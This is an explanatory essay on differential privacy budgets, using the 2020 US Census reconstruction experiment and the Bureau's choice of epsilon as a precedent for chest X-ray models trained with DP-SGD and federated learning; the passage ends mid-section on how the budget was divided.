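# The 2020 US Census privacy budget as a precedent for medical imaging models trained across hospitals

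## What a privacy budget is, in a published table and in a trained model

A statistical office that publishes population tables and a group of hospitals that trains one diagnostic model on its patients' scans both release something computed from confidential records. In each case, someone must choose a privacy budget, the number that sets the trade-off between the accuracy of the release and the confidentiality of the records, because the mathematics doesn't determine what that number should be.

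Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result, and the privacy budget is the number that sets that limit. To stay within it, the publisher adds random noise to what it computes. A larger budget means less noise and a weaker guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the tables of the 2020 Census. Medical researchers now apply it to neural networks that read X-rays. How to choose the budget is an open question even for the people who built the Census system. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) write that they have no definitive answer. In *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, the technical account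 of the Bureau's software, Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) leave the choice to policymakers.

### The definition

Suppose a town has 523 women aged 52, and one of them is Jessie. If the census office prints 523, anyone who already knows about the other 522 learns Jessie's age. If the office first adds a random whole number, usually zero or close to it, a printed 523 could also have come from an otherwise identical town in which Jessie's record shows a different age. Differential privacy limits how many times more likely 523 can be in one case than in the other.

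Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant 2.718… and ε (epsilon) is what the Bureau calls the privacy-loss budget. With a standard kind of noise for counts, an office working at ε = 1 prints the true figure 46% of the time and a figure one too low 17% of the time. The ratio of the two is 2.7, or e¹. At ε = 4 it prints the true figure 96% of the time, and the ratio is 55. The larger budget makes the table much more accurate but leaves Jessie much less protected. The probabilities in the formula come only from the noise, so the cap holds whatever the attacker already knows and however much computing power they have.

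Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two ways. The Bureau had already published the exact national population, so its definition keeps the number of records fixed and changes the contents of one. Researchers who train models usually add or remove a record instead. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an ε under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only 2ε under the Bureau's.

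Some useful kinds of noise cannot meet the cap for every output. Noise from the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, very occasionally produces a value so far out that the ratio becomes enormous. A looser definition therefore adds a small allowance, δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter δ limits the chance of complete exposure. A procedure that picked one of n records at random and published it outright would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. The Bureau commissioned a study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), the resulting study, explains δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails. Kifer and colleagues call this reading a common mistake. In general, the chance of a loss above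 ε can be larger than δ. The reading is safe for the Census because Abowd and colleagues deliberately used a conversion that overstates δ.

That conversion was necessary because the Bureau did its bookkeeping in a different unit, ρ (rho), which belongs to a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. Instead of capping the single worst ratio, the variant caps a whole family of averages. For every number α above 1,

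D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρα

where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Few people can say what a given ρ means for a person in the data. The Bureau's team accepted that because the variant suits Gaussian noise, which gave them substantially more accurate tables for their purposes. To turn ρ into a more familiar budget, one first fixes δ and then computes

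ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

The Bureau's overall setting for its redistricting data, people and housing units together, was ρ = 2.63. With δ at one in ten billion the formula gives an ε of 18.2; with δ at one in a million, 14.7. The noise is identical in both cases. Anyone who quotes an ε without its δ has therefore left out half of the statement, and Abowd and colleagues warn that even the pair gives a very incomplete picture of what a given ρ protects. (The Bureau's own published values differ slightly from the formula's, since, as JASON notes, it used a somewhat tighter conversion. Its headline figure of 19.61 is higher because the Bureau converted the shares for people and for housing units separately and then added the two results.)

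The word "budget" comes from a property called composition. If one release has a budget of ε₁ and another release from the same records has ε₂, the two together have at most ε₁ + ε₂. A publisher can fix a total and divide it among tables, and every later table draws on the same total. The ρ values add up in the same way. One of the Bureau's queries counted the people of Fairfax County, Virginia, by voting age and by 63 combinations of race. It produced 126 numbers and used 0.0175 of the 2.63, which gives the noise on each number a standard deviation of about 7.6 people. Running the same query in every other county uses little more of the budget, because each person lives in only one county.

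Adding privacy losses in ρ and converting the total to ε also gives a tighter bound than adding them in ε. With δ at one in ten billion, a release with ρ = 1 has an ε of 10.6. Two such releases have a total ρ of 2, which converts to an ε of 15.6, whereas adding their ε values would give 21.2.

Older protection methods have no such arithmetic. An office that withholds sensitive cells may publish two tables that each follow its rules but together reveal a record, much as three equations can determine three unknowns when no single equation can.

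Anyone can do further calculations on the noisy output, known as post-processing, without using more of the privacy budget, provided they do not go back to the confidential records. The Bureau could therefore change negative counts to zeros without using any more of its budget. Similarly, a hospital group that has trained a model under a budget can copy the model or answer a million queries with it without weakening the guarantee for the training data.

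### How far an attacker's belief can rise

Kifer and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of an attacker's guess, because an exponent is a poor basis for a policy discussion. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one person has cancer and already knows everything else in the dataset. The attacker's odds of guessing correctly are at most e^ε times what they would be if the publisher had replaced that person's record with another.

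If the attacker's belief without the person's record is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, a belief of 2.7%. At ε = 4 they can rise to 55 to 99 (36%), and at ε = 8 to 2,981 to 99 (97%). The same calculation gives the ceilings below for other budgets and starting beliefs.

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | Ceiling, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
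|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Near 20 the ceiling is empty. An attacker who started at one chance in a million could end at 99.8% without any breach of the guarantee. (Kifer and colleagues also prove a bound on the ratio of the two probabilities, which covers attackers who are unsure about other people's records. It is looser: from 1% at ε = 4 it permits 55%.)

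The starting belief in this table is what the attacker would believe after seeing the publication if the publisher had left out the person's own record, not what the attacker believed before the publication. Kifer and colleagues illustrate the difference with the first large American study to link smoking and cancer, which followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972. An insurer can infer from that study that a smoker born in 1985 runs a high risk of lung cancer, but the study cannot have breached the smoker's confidentiality, since their data were never in it. Differential privacy limits only what an attacker gains from the person's own record, not general knowledge of this kind. The distinction suits medicine, where models are trained to learn things about people whose scans they have never processed.

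### Why a real attack usually does worse than the ceiling

The ceiling describes the most revealing output the noise could produce, and most outputs reveal less. Suppose a publisher answers the same yes-or-no question about one person twice, with separate noise at ε = 1 each time, for a total of 2. The attacker's odds grow by the full factor of e² only if both answers are true, which happens 53% of the time. In 39% of cases the answers contradict each other and the attacker learns nothing, and in the other 7% both are false and mislead the attacker. When a publisher spreads its budget over many noisy counts, the chance that all the errors favour the attacker becomes negligible. The budget also covers many kinds of counts, and an attacker looking for one fact, such as a person's race, can use only the counts related to it.

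Kifer and colleagues calculated how much this matters at the actual Census settings. They imagined an attacker who has two complete versions of the confidential census, differing in one person's record, and must tell from the noisy counts which version the Bureau used. They simulated the noise a million times for each version. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best possible test detects the altered record 49% of the time. The detection rate rises to 74% at a 5% false alarm rate and 84% at 10%.

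An ε of 18 would by itself permit a test that almost never fails, so that number alone badly overstates the danger. But 49% is still worrying, since blind guessing would score 1%. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who started from a belief of 1% and got a positive result from the test that scores 49% would end at about 33%, which is roughly the table's figure for an ε of 4.

No real attacker has the whole census minus one entry, and it takes experiments to find out how well a realistic attacker would do. When JASON reviewed the system in January 2022, it found the theory sound but the effect on actual disclosure risk "not well quantified". A large ε means that the formula no longer rules out a successful attack, not that an attack would succeed. Any reassurance then has to come from the finer analysis that Kifer and colleagues carried out, or from trying the attacks.

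### Training a model under a budget

A diagnostic model is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Unlike a published table, it has no cells to add noise to. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match the doctors' labels. For each training image, a computer calculates the gradient, a list showing how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that image. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of images, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats. An unusual image can change the parameters a lot, and traces of it may stay in the finished model.

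Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits that pull. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) used it to train chest X-ray classifiers, most of them with 49.5 million parameters, and listed their settings in unusual detail. One of their datasets, CheXpert from Stanford, has 115,458 training images. Each training step went as follows.

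1. Sample a batch. Every image enters with the same small probability, independently of the others. For CheXpert this was 1 in 902, so a batch held about 128 images.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each image in the batch.
3. Clip it. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to exactly C; otherwise leave it alone. With C = 4, the setting for the larger network, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 3 stays as it is.
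4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C. The factor σ is the noise multiplier, the size of the noise relative to the largest influence that one image may have.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
6. Account for the loss. A program called a privacy accountant adds this step's privacy loss to the running total and converts the total to an ε.

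Steps 2 to 5 fit into one line. With gᵢ for the gradient of image i, ‖gᵢ‖ for its length and L for the expected batch size, the update uses

g̃ = (1/L) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + Gaussian noise with variance σ²C² ]

In a census, one person can change any count by at most one. Clipping sets a similar limit in training. No image can move the gradient sum by more than C, so the trainer knows how much noise will mask its contribution. One pass through CheXpert takes 902 of these steps, each of which uses a little of the privacy budget, and composition bounds the total. The finished model is post-processing of the noisy updates, so releasing it uses no more of the budget.

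Whoever trains the model chooses the sampling rate, the clipping limit C, the noise multiplier σ, the number of passes, δ, and the accountant's method of adding up privacy loss. These determine ε. In practice, people mostly work backwards from a target ε. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fixed a target ε, a δ and a schedule of 150 passes, and used software to find a σ that fit. They then stopped each run early, when its ε was just under a round figure such as 1 or 3. On one dataset, the best version of a model appeared when ε had reached only 0.2. They could not claim 0.2 as its guarantee, because they had picked that version after watching the whole run, and the budget must cover everything they used to pick it.

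They also had to choose δ, and they set it at 6 in a million throughout. For CheXpert this is slightly below 1/n, as convention requires. In a further experiment they pooled four datasets into a training set of 410,927 images, for which the same δ is about two and a half times 1/n. The practical harm is probably slight, because Gaussian noise never exposes a record outright, but a reader who saw only ε could not tell that δ was above the conventional limit.

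### Several hospitals, and what counts as one record

Federated learning lets hospitals train a common model when they cannot or will not put their scans in one place, as is often the case. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back the changes to the parameters, and the coordinator combines these updates into the next version. The scans stay at the hospitals, but an attacker may be able to recover patient data from the updates, which are computed directly from it. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, describes two ways to add the noise: the coordinator can add it after combining the updates, or each hospital can add it before sending its update. If the coordinator adds it, the hospitals have to trust the coordinator with their raw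 updates, much as Americans have to trust the Census Bureau with their raw answers. Hospitals that add their own noise don't need that trust.

Wherever the noise is added, applying differential privacy requires choosing what counts as one record. The choice is simple for the Census, which has one record per person. A hospital network could define a record in three ways, and an ε of 1 means something different under each.

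The smallest unit is the image. DP-SGD in its standard form protects single training examples, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say that their guarantees cover each radiograph, not each patient. Their CheXpert subset has 157,878 images of 57,872 patients, an average of 2.7 per patient, and people with chronic illness tend to have more. For a patient with four images, applying the formula four times in a row turns an image-level ε of 1 into a patient-level ε of 4 and also increases δ. In the table above, this is the increase from 2.7% to 36%.

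A patient-level guarantee covers everything a person contributed, as the Census guarantee does, and is presumably what patients would understand by a promise of privacy. It requires the trainer to sample and clip all of a patient's images together, so that the limit C applies to the person. Opacus, the software library used in the X-ray study, instead clips each image separately. The trainer also has to know which images belong to the same patient, but one of the study's five datasets, VinDr-CXR, has no patient identifiers. A person treated at two hospitals would count as two patients unless the hospitals matched their records.

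The largest unit is a hospital's whole dataset. Here D and D′ differ by everything one site holds, and the guarantee limits what anyone can learn about that site, including whether it took part. The coordinator clips each hospital's entire update to a fixed length and scales the noise to that length. This also protects every patient in the hospital, since no patient can change the update by more than the hospital can. The noise distorts the combined update much more when few hospitals take part. With five hospitals and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of at least a fifth of the length of the whole combined update. A Census table or a large batch of images combines far more contributors, so noise scaled the same way distorts the total less.

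## The reconstruction experiment that the Bureau used to justify the change

The Census Bureau's case for a privacy budget began with an attack its own staff ran on the published tables of the 2010 Census. They rebuilt individual records from the counts, attached names from outside files, and checked the results against people's confidential answers. The Bureau concluded that its existing protection, record swapping, no longer satisfied the law. Outside researchers replied that the attack did little better than guesswork, and they were right about the figures the Bureau first publicised. A later, fuller account makes a strong case that the attack works against a much smaller group of people.

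### Swapping, and the law it had to satisfy

Section 9 of Title 13, the part of the US Code that governs the census, forbids the Bureau to make "any publication whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" under that title "can be identified". The statute does not define "identified". The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that the word could cover only names and addresses, or also characteristics such as age and race, or even facts about a whole group. The Bureau has come to read it broadly, so that a table breaks the law if someone can use it to learn which race a particular person reported.

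For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. Before making any tables, it selected some households and swapped each one's location with that of another household with the same number of people and the same number of adults. It was more likely to select households in thinly populated blocks (the smallest census areas, some with a single resident) and households with a member whose race was unique in the block. As a result, anyone who saw just one 40-year-old Asian woman in a block's table could not be certain that she lived there.

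The weakness of swapping is that it leaves most households where they are. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), the Bureau's full account of the experiment, gives the example of a 1% swap rate, at which an attacker can be 99% confident that any given record is unaltered. In the actual 2010 file, 96% of records still matched people's answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity after swapping.

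The Bureau also held tables to a much looser standard than files of individual records. It released individual records from 2010 only as a 10% sample, named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and showed no category with fewer than 10,000 people nationwide. It set no such minimums for tables. It published more than 150 billion statistics, most of them for single blocks, on the assumption that counts would hide individuals. If someone can turn the counts back into records, the Bureau has in effect published a file that its own rules prohibited.

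### From counts to names

Each published count can be written as an equation about the unknown individual records. For example, if one table shows exactly one man aged 21 in a block, and another table, covering only the block's Black residents, also shows exactly one man aged 21, then that man must be Black. Abowd and colleagues took about 5 billion statistics from 34 sets of tables, wrote them as equations, and used optimisation software to find records that satisfied them all. This produced a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people in the census.

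The block tables group ages above 21 into bands of two to five years. When ages had to match only to the level of detail in the tables, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched a real response from the same block on all five characteristics. The figure was 46.6% when the exact year of age had to match. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables. For those blocks, an attacker can prove without confidential data that the rebuilt records are identical to those in the Bureau's swapped file, apart from the exact ages.

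The rebuilt records have no names, so the team linked them to files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial data companies around 2010. If the files listed a 34-year-old woman in a block, and the rebuilt records for that block included a 34-year-old woman, the team assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the named woman. The team counted the re-identification as confirmed if her actual census response matched.

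According to the National Academies panel, the Bureau's 2021 affidavits put confirmed re-identifications at 17% of the population using commercial files. The figure rose to 58% when the Bureau replaced those files with the census's own records, to imitate an attacker with much better data. The full account, which also accepts matches on age band, gives higher totals of 68.5 million people with the commercial files and 208.5 million with the census records. The attacker's inferences were right 41% of the time with the commercial files and 78% of the time with the census records.

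### How well would a guesser do?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national distribution, then drew another 10,000 combinations of age and sex and looked for each one in each block, finding a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.48% match rate that the Bureau had reported at the time for its reconstruction when it required exact age to match.

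Ruggles and Van Riper's method overstates how well random guessing works, because one real woman of 34 can serve as the match for several imaginary ones. Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only once, and they call match rates computed without this rule spurious. Guessing also does badly in the smallest blocks, where people are most exposed. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the random draws got age and sex right 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction got age, sex, race and ethnicity right about 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper do not deny that the records can be rebuilt. They write that a single published table can easily be rearranged into near-perfect individual records, except that it groups ages into five-year bands, but they dispute that this tells an attacker anything new.

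The critics turned out to be right about the headline figures. When Abowd and colleagues ran the comparison on real data, an attacker with the commercial files who ignored the reconstruction and guessed each block's most common race and ethnicity got 76.3 million people right, against 68.5 million for an attacker who used the reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) had already made a similar point with real 2010 data. Even if the Bureau had published the confidential records themselves, the same attacker would have got only 82.8 million right, not much more than by guessing. So the 17% and 58% from the affidavits don't measure how much confidential information the tables revealed.

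The Bureau answers that totals are the wrong measure because they include general knowledge, like the insurer's knowledge about smokers. Lincoln County, West Virginia, is 96.7% White, so anyone can infer with 96.7% confidence that a given resident is White, whether or not that resident returned a form. The Bureau argues for examining people who differ from their neighbours, because a guess based on the neighbours would be wrong about them.

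The table gives the share of the attacker's inferences about race and ethnicity that were correct. Except in the first row, the attacker has accurate census data on who lives in each block and on their sex and age.

| Whom the attacker targets | Guessing the block's commonest group | Guessing in proportion to the block's mix | Using the rebuilt 2010 records | Using the confidential records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
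| Everyone, with commercial files | 45.9% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| Everyone | 76.6% | 66.3% | 77.9% | 86.1% |
| People outside their block's commonest group | 0.9% | 16.0% | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| Those among them who are unique in sex and age band, in blocks with one solution | 2.5% | 20.2% | 95.2% | 100% |

The first column is a weak baseline in the last two rows, because guessing the most common group is almost by definition wrong for people outside it. Proportional guessing is the fairer comparison, but in the last row it reaches only 20%, against 95% for the attack. The baseline objection does not explain that gap. If one of these people had not answered the census, the attacker would have had no record to link to them.

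However, the result covers far fewer people than the headlines did. The figure of 3.4 million people in the abstract of the full account is the size of the group in the last row. The attack produced a link for 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those links were correct, which is roughly three quarters of 1% of the population. With the commercial files, it linked 560,000 people correctly. The success rate was again 95%, but Abowd and colleagues calculated it only for people whom the commercial files placed in the correct block. Across all the commercial files, only 37% of usable entries agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. A real attacker in 2010 would not have known which entries were out of date and could not have been 95% sure of any of them.

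The figure of 2.3 million may also be too low, because the attack used only a fraction of the tables and added only race and ethnicity to the attacker's files. Other tables covered household composition, and Abowd and colleagues expect that the same method could expose same-sex couples, adopted children or older people living alone, who would be hard to identify by guessing from their neighbours' data. They outline how to extend the reconstruction to household composition but did not do it. Ruggles and Van Riper reply that census answers are not very sensitive and that much of the information is available from voter and property records. This is a fair argument about harm but a weaker legal one, because section 9 makes no exception for facts available elsewhere and commercial files often lack children's race and ethnicity.

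### The other objections

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection to the claim of 179 million re-identifications (the 58% figure). He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities to the same records, so confirming one proves little. According to the full account, this objection does not apply to the 97 million people, 31% of the population, who live in blocks where only one set of records fits the tables. For everyone else, more than one set fits. All 2.3 million people in the strongest result live in single-solution blocks.

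Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, add that the quality of a reconstruction exaggerates the risk of re-identification. This criticism applies fairly strongly to the Bureau's decision because, according to Abowd and colleagues, the Bureau chose differential privacy in 2018 based only on the reconstruction results available at the time. The analysis of people who differ from their neighbours came later.

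Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that traditional methods, properly used, can prevent reconstruction, and that the geographic level at which an office releases exact counts matters more than the method it chooses. When the Bureau tested one traditional method, swapping 5% of housing units, the attack was still correct for 97% of the most exposed people to whom it could link a record. Swapping 50% lowered that figure to 78% but made most statistics far less accurate than under the 2020 system. Withholding small cells under the rules of the 1980 Census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables, which states need to draw districts of equal population.

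These tests are less decisive than they look. Unlike the real procedure, the experimental swapping did not favour the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the 5% version left 95% of the rebuilt records correct, compared with 74% under the actual 2010 swapping. Neither alternative involved publishing exact counts only for larger areas. JASON's view of that option was close to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's. It found that block-level data posed the greatest risk and that the main uses of the detailed tables on age and households did not need data at that level. It recommended that the Bureau avoid releasing those tables by block. Redistricting does need block-level data, so coarser geography could have replaced noise in only some of the 2020 tables.

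The National Academies panel knew of no case in which an outsider had re-identified people from swapped census tables. Ron Jarmin, the Bureau's deputy director, wrote in 2019 that the accuracy of the reconstructed data was limited and that confirming a match required access to internal records. Abowd and colleagues respond that malicious users do not advertise their methods, and that an attacker could estimate the success rate from a small survey without confirming every match. Both points are sound, but they show only that the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, not that an attack has happened. The panel could not settle the matter because the Bureau had not made the full method available to it.

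### What the experiment implies for epsilon

JASON completed its review after the affidavits but before the full account. It complained that risk was poorly quantified, so the Bureau could not weigh concrete risks when choosing among methods of protection. JASON also found it unclear whether the protection the Bureau had adopted was enough to address the vulnerabilities. It judged the current interpretation of Title 13 incompatible with the modern technical understanding of privacy, and advised the Bureau to seek to have the law clarified or changed. A flat ban on identification is indeed hard to reconcile with a method that permits some leakage at any budget above zero.

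JASON asked for an experiment measuring how well an attacker can infer the race of people who differ from most of their block, and Abowd and colleagues have since published one. JASON also wanted the Bureau to study how disclosure risk changes with the privacy parameters, which is the experiment that could help someone choose a budget. It would involve running the same attack at several values of epsilon and recording where it stops working.

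The full account of the experiment reports one test of the 2020 software at the settings the Bureau used for its detailed tables on age, race and households. The team ran the 2010 data through the software, and the attacker's success rate for the most exposed group fell from 95% to 22%, about what proportional guessing achieves. The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP), the Bureau committee that set the privacy budget, had an analysis of this kind when it approved those settings in October 2022, more than a year after the redistricting data became public.

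This is good evidence that the chosen settings defeat this attack, which we could not infer from an epsilon near 20 alone. Abowd and colleagues caution that the system may still be vulnerable to undiscovered attacks. A larger budget might have stopped the same attack with less damage to the counts, while stopping a more sophisticated attack might require a smaller budget. The experiment gave the Bureau a reason to replace swapping, but because it tested only one setting, it gives no reason to prefer that setting to a budget half or twice the size.

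## How the Bureau arrived at an epsilon of 19.61

The reconstruction experiment led the Bureau to adopt a privacy budget but did not establish how large it should be. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018) lists setting epsilon among the Bureau's early difficulties, along with finding qualified staff. Between September 2019 and June 2021, DSEP raised epsilon from 6 to 19.61, mainly by considering how accurate the tables had to be. The risk to individuals had more influence on how the Bureau divided the budget than on its size.

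### From 6 to 19.61

The Bureau tuned its software on the 2010 answers, because settings chosen by looking at the 2020 answers would have revealed something about them. It ran the 2010 answers through the TopDown Algorithm, which adds noise to counts from the nation down to single blocks and then makes the counts consistent. It published the results as demonstration data, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had.

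DSEP considered the budget for the first release on 12 September 2019. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) records an epsilon of 6.0, with 4 for the file on people and 2 for the file on housing and households. It also states that the Bureau aimed to use the lowest epsilon that would support the "legitimate needs" of its users. The 6.0 applied only to the demonstration data, and DSEP was to decide on the budget for the census itself later.

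The table gives the epsilons as the Bureau announced them, and the total ρ where it used that unit.

| Version | Epsilon, people | Epsilon, housing | Sum | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1885 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.095 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 2.63 |

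The first row conflicts with a later statement by the Bureau. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives an epsilon of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing in all four releases from 2019 and 2020. Abowd and colleagues, in their account of the TopDown Algorithm, report that the first two releases used the values DSEP had approved, 4 for people and 2 for housing, under the strict definition with no δ. After May 2020 the Bureau switched to Gaussian noise and to accounting in ρ. It also limited the release to the redistricting tables, which left the housing file with only one table to support, on whether homes were occupied. The new settings were a ρ of 0.185 for people and 0.0035 for housing. At a δ of one in ten billion, the simple formula converts these to epsilons of about 4.3 and 0.6, and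 the Bureau's tighter conversion gives slightly less. The April 2021 statement therefore fits the third and fourth releases but not the housing budget of the first two.

The Bureau deliberately kept the budget low and roughly constant through these four releases, so that any gain in accuracy would come from better software. It never meant the budgets of 4 or 6 as forecasts of the final figure.

The Bureau's documents give the same final values of ρ, 2.56 for people and 0.07 for housing, but different values of epsilon. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021), a handbook for data users, converts the combined ρ to an epsilon of 17.44. The Bureau instead announced 19.61, the sum of separate epsilons for people and housing, to keep the figure comparable with earlier ones. The 19.61 figure understates the change since 2019, because it covers only the redistricting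 tables, while the original 6.0 also covered many of the detailed tables on age and households.

### What DSEP saw in 2019

The National Academies' *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* (2020) records a workshop where Bureau staff members Philip Leclerc and Matthew Spence presented results they had shown DSEP that September. They had run the software on Virginia's data at nine values of epsilon between 0.01 and 16. At 0.01, some counties lost half their population and others tripled, and the age chart for the small city of Winchester showed, in Spence's words, that "basically everyone is 46 and female". At 1, county populations came within 10% of the true figures. Even at 16, Winchester's counts for single years of age had significant errors.

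To measure privacy, the staff repeated the reconstruction attack on the noisy output. The share of the population they could correctly re-identify fell from 17% with the published 2010 tables to 8.2% at an epsilon of 16 and about 6% at an epsilon of 6. As epsilon rose above 16, the share seemed to level off at around 9%.

These results gave the Bureau little basis for choosing a specific epsilon. The attack worked almost as well at an epsilon of 16 as at a far larger one. The percentages, like the original experiment's headline figures, also included guesses that happened to be correct. Leclerc acknowledged at the workshop that the Bureau needed to be careful about the baseline.

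Users could argue about the accuracy results in detail. Qian Cai, a demographer at the University of Virginia, reported that using the demonstration data would raise the calculated teenage pregnancy rate in the city of Emporia from 5% to 66%. Leclerc asked users not to fixate on values of epsilon. He said the Bureau most needed them to state, in numbers, how much accuracy each use required.

### The redistricting target

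The Bureau first produced such a statement for redistricting. States use the census tables to draw electoral districts, and the Department of Justice examines some of those districts under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in voting. That examination can depend on whether a minority group makes up more than half of a district.

Under the resulting target, which Abowd and colleagues describe, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area of at least 500 people had to be within five percentage points of its enumerated share at least 95% of the time. For example, if 330 of the 600 people enumerated in a town were Hispanic (55%), the published share should fall between 50% and 60% at least 95% of the time. The new districts did not exist yet, so the team tested the target on counties, towns, reservations and other areas whose boundaries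 they knew.

DSEP's rule then becomes a problem in optimisation. If ρᵢ is the budget for the i-th set of counts,

minimise ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ, subject to the accuracy targets

Designers of differentially private software usually take the privacy budget as given and look for the greatest accuracy it allows. The Bureau instead started with the accuracy it needed and set the budget to whatever level that required.

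The team had to find that budget by trial, because no formula predicts the errors that remain after post-processing. For each geographic level, they first found the smallest ρ that met the target with no noise at the other levels. They then combined the levels from the top down, starting with the nation and the states. They gave each the budget found for it alone, left the lower levels without noise, and raised both budgets in proportion until the tables met the target again. Next, they added the counties, raised all three budgets, and continued this way down to the blocks. The tuning took about five months and more than 600 runs. It ended at a ρ of 1.095, which the Bureau announced in April 2021 as an epsilon of 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing.

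Each run was so demanding that the team usually checked the 95% target across many places in a single run rather than across many runs for one place. They later tested the April settings with 25 independent runs, which confirmed the result.

The Bureau said in April that the new data would fully satisfy its redistricting criteria. If redistricting had been the only legitimate need, DSEP's rule would have required it to stop at an epsilon of 12.2. That figure also depends on the values the Bureau chose after consulting users: five points, 95% and 500 people. Stricter or looser values would have produced a different epsilon.

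### What users asked for in 2021

Tuning for accurate racial shares in small areas made other statistics for counties and tracts (areas of about 4,000 people) less accurate. The Bureau released the April data in two versions, one at the new budget and one at the old budget of 0.1885, so that users could separate the effects of the budget and the tuning. In one month it received 48 detailed comments and recommendations from two advisory committees. DSEP met for four and a half hours in total between 3 and 8 June, and the Bureau announced the result on 9 June.

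The U.S. Census Bureau's announcement, *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), describes the requests and the Bureau's responses, which included changes to the software. Users had found that figures for tribal areas were less accurate than before. The TopDown Algorithm adds noise to units that nest inside each other, such as tracts within counties. A reservation or town that cuts across these units must be assembled from many pieces, each with its own noise. The Bureau regrouped the blocks so that such areas needed fewer pieces. It also adjusted the post-processing because users had complained that errors differed systematically between large and small places and between diverse and homogeneous ones.

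Other requests required a larger budget. Users wanted more accurate statistics on race and ethnicity at many levels, and better figures for tracts, towns and townships. They also wanted better occupancy rates for areas larger than a block. DSEP raised the ρ for people from 1.05 to 2.56 and the ρ for housing from 0.045 to 0.07.

DSEP refused one request, from users who wanted nearly perfect data for single blocks. The Bureau replied that this would undermine any working system of disclosure avoidance. The reconstruction attack had also used block tables, so granting the request would have defeated the purpose of the change.

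The Bureau described 19.61 as "exponentially higher" than 12.2. In the worst case the definition allows, the difference multiplies an attacker's odds by a further 1,650. In return, the tables became more accurate than the redistricting target required. In tests on the 2010 data, even places with 200 to 249 residents now met the target, which applied only to places with at least 500.

### How the Bureau divided the budget

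Each person appears once in the counts at every geographic level, so the budgets of the levels add up to the total. Within a level, the Bureau divided the budget again among queries, which are sets of counts such as population by race. The noise on each number in a query has a standard deviation of

σ = 1 / √(ρ × share of the level × share of the query)

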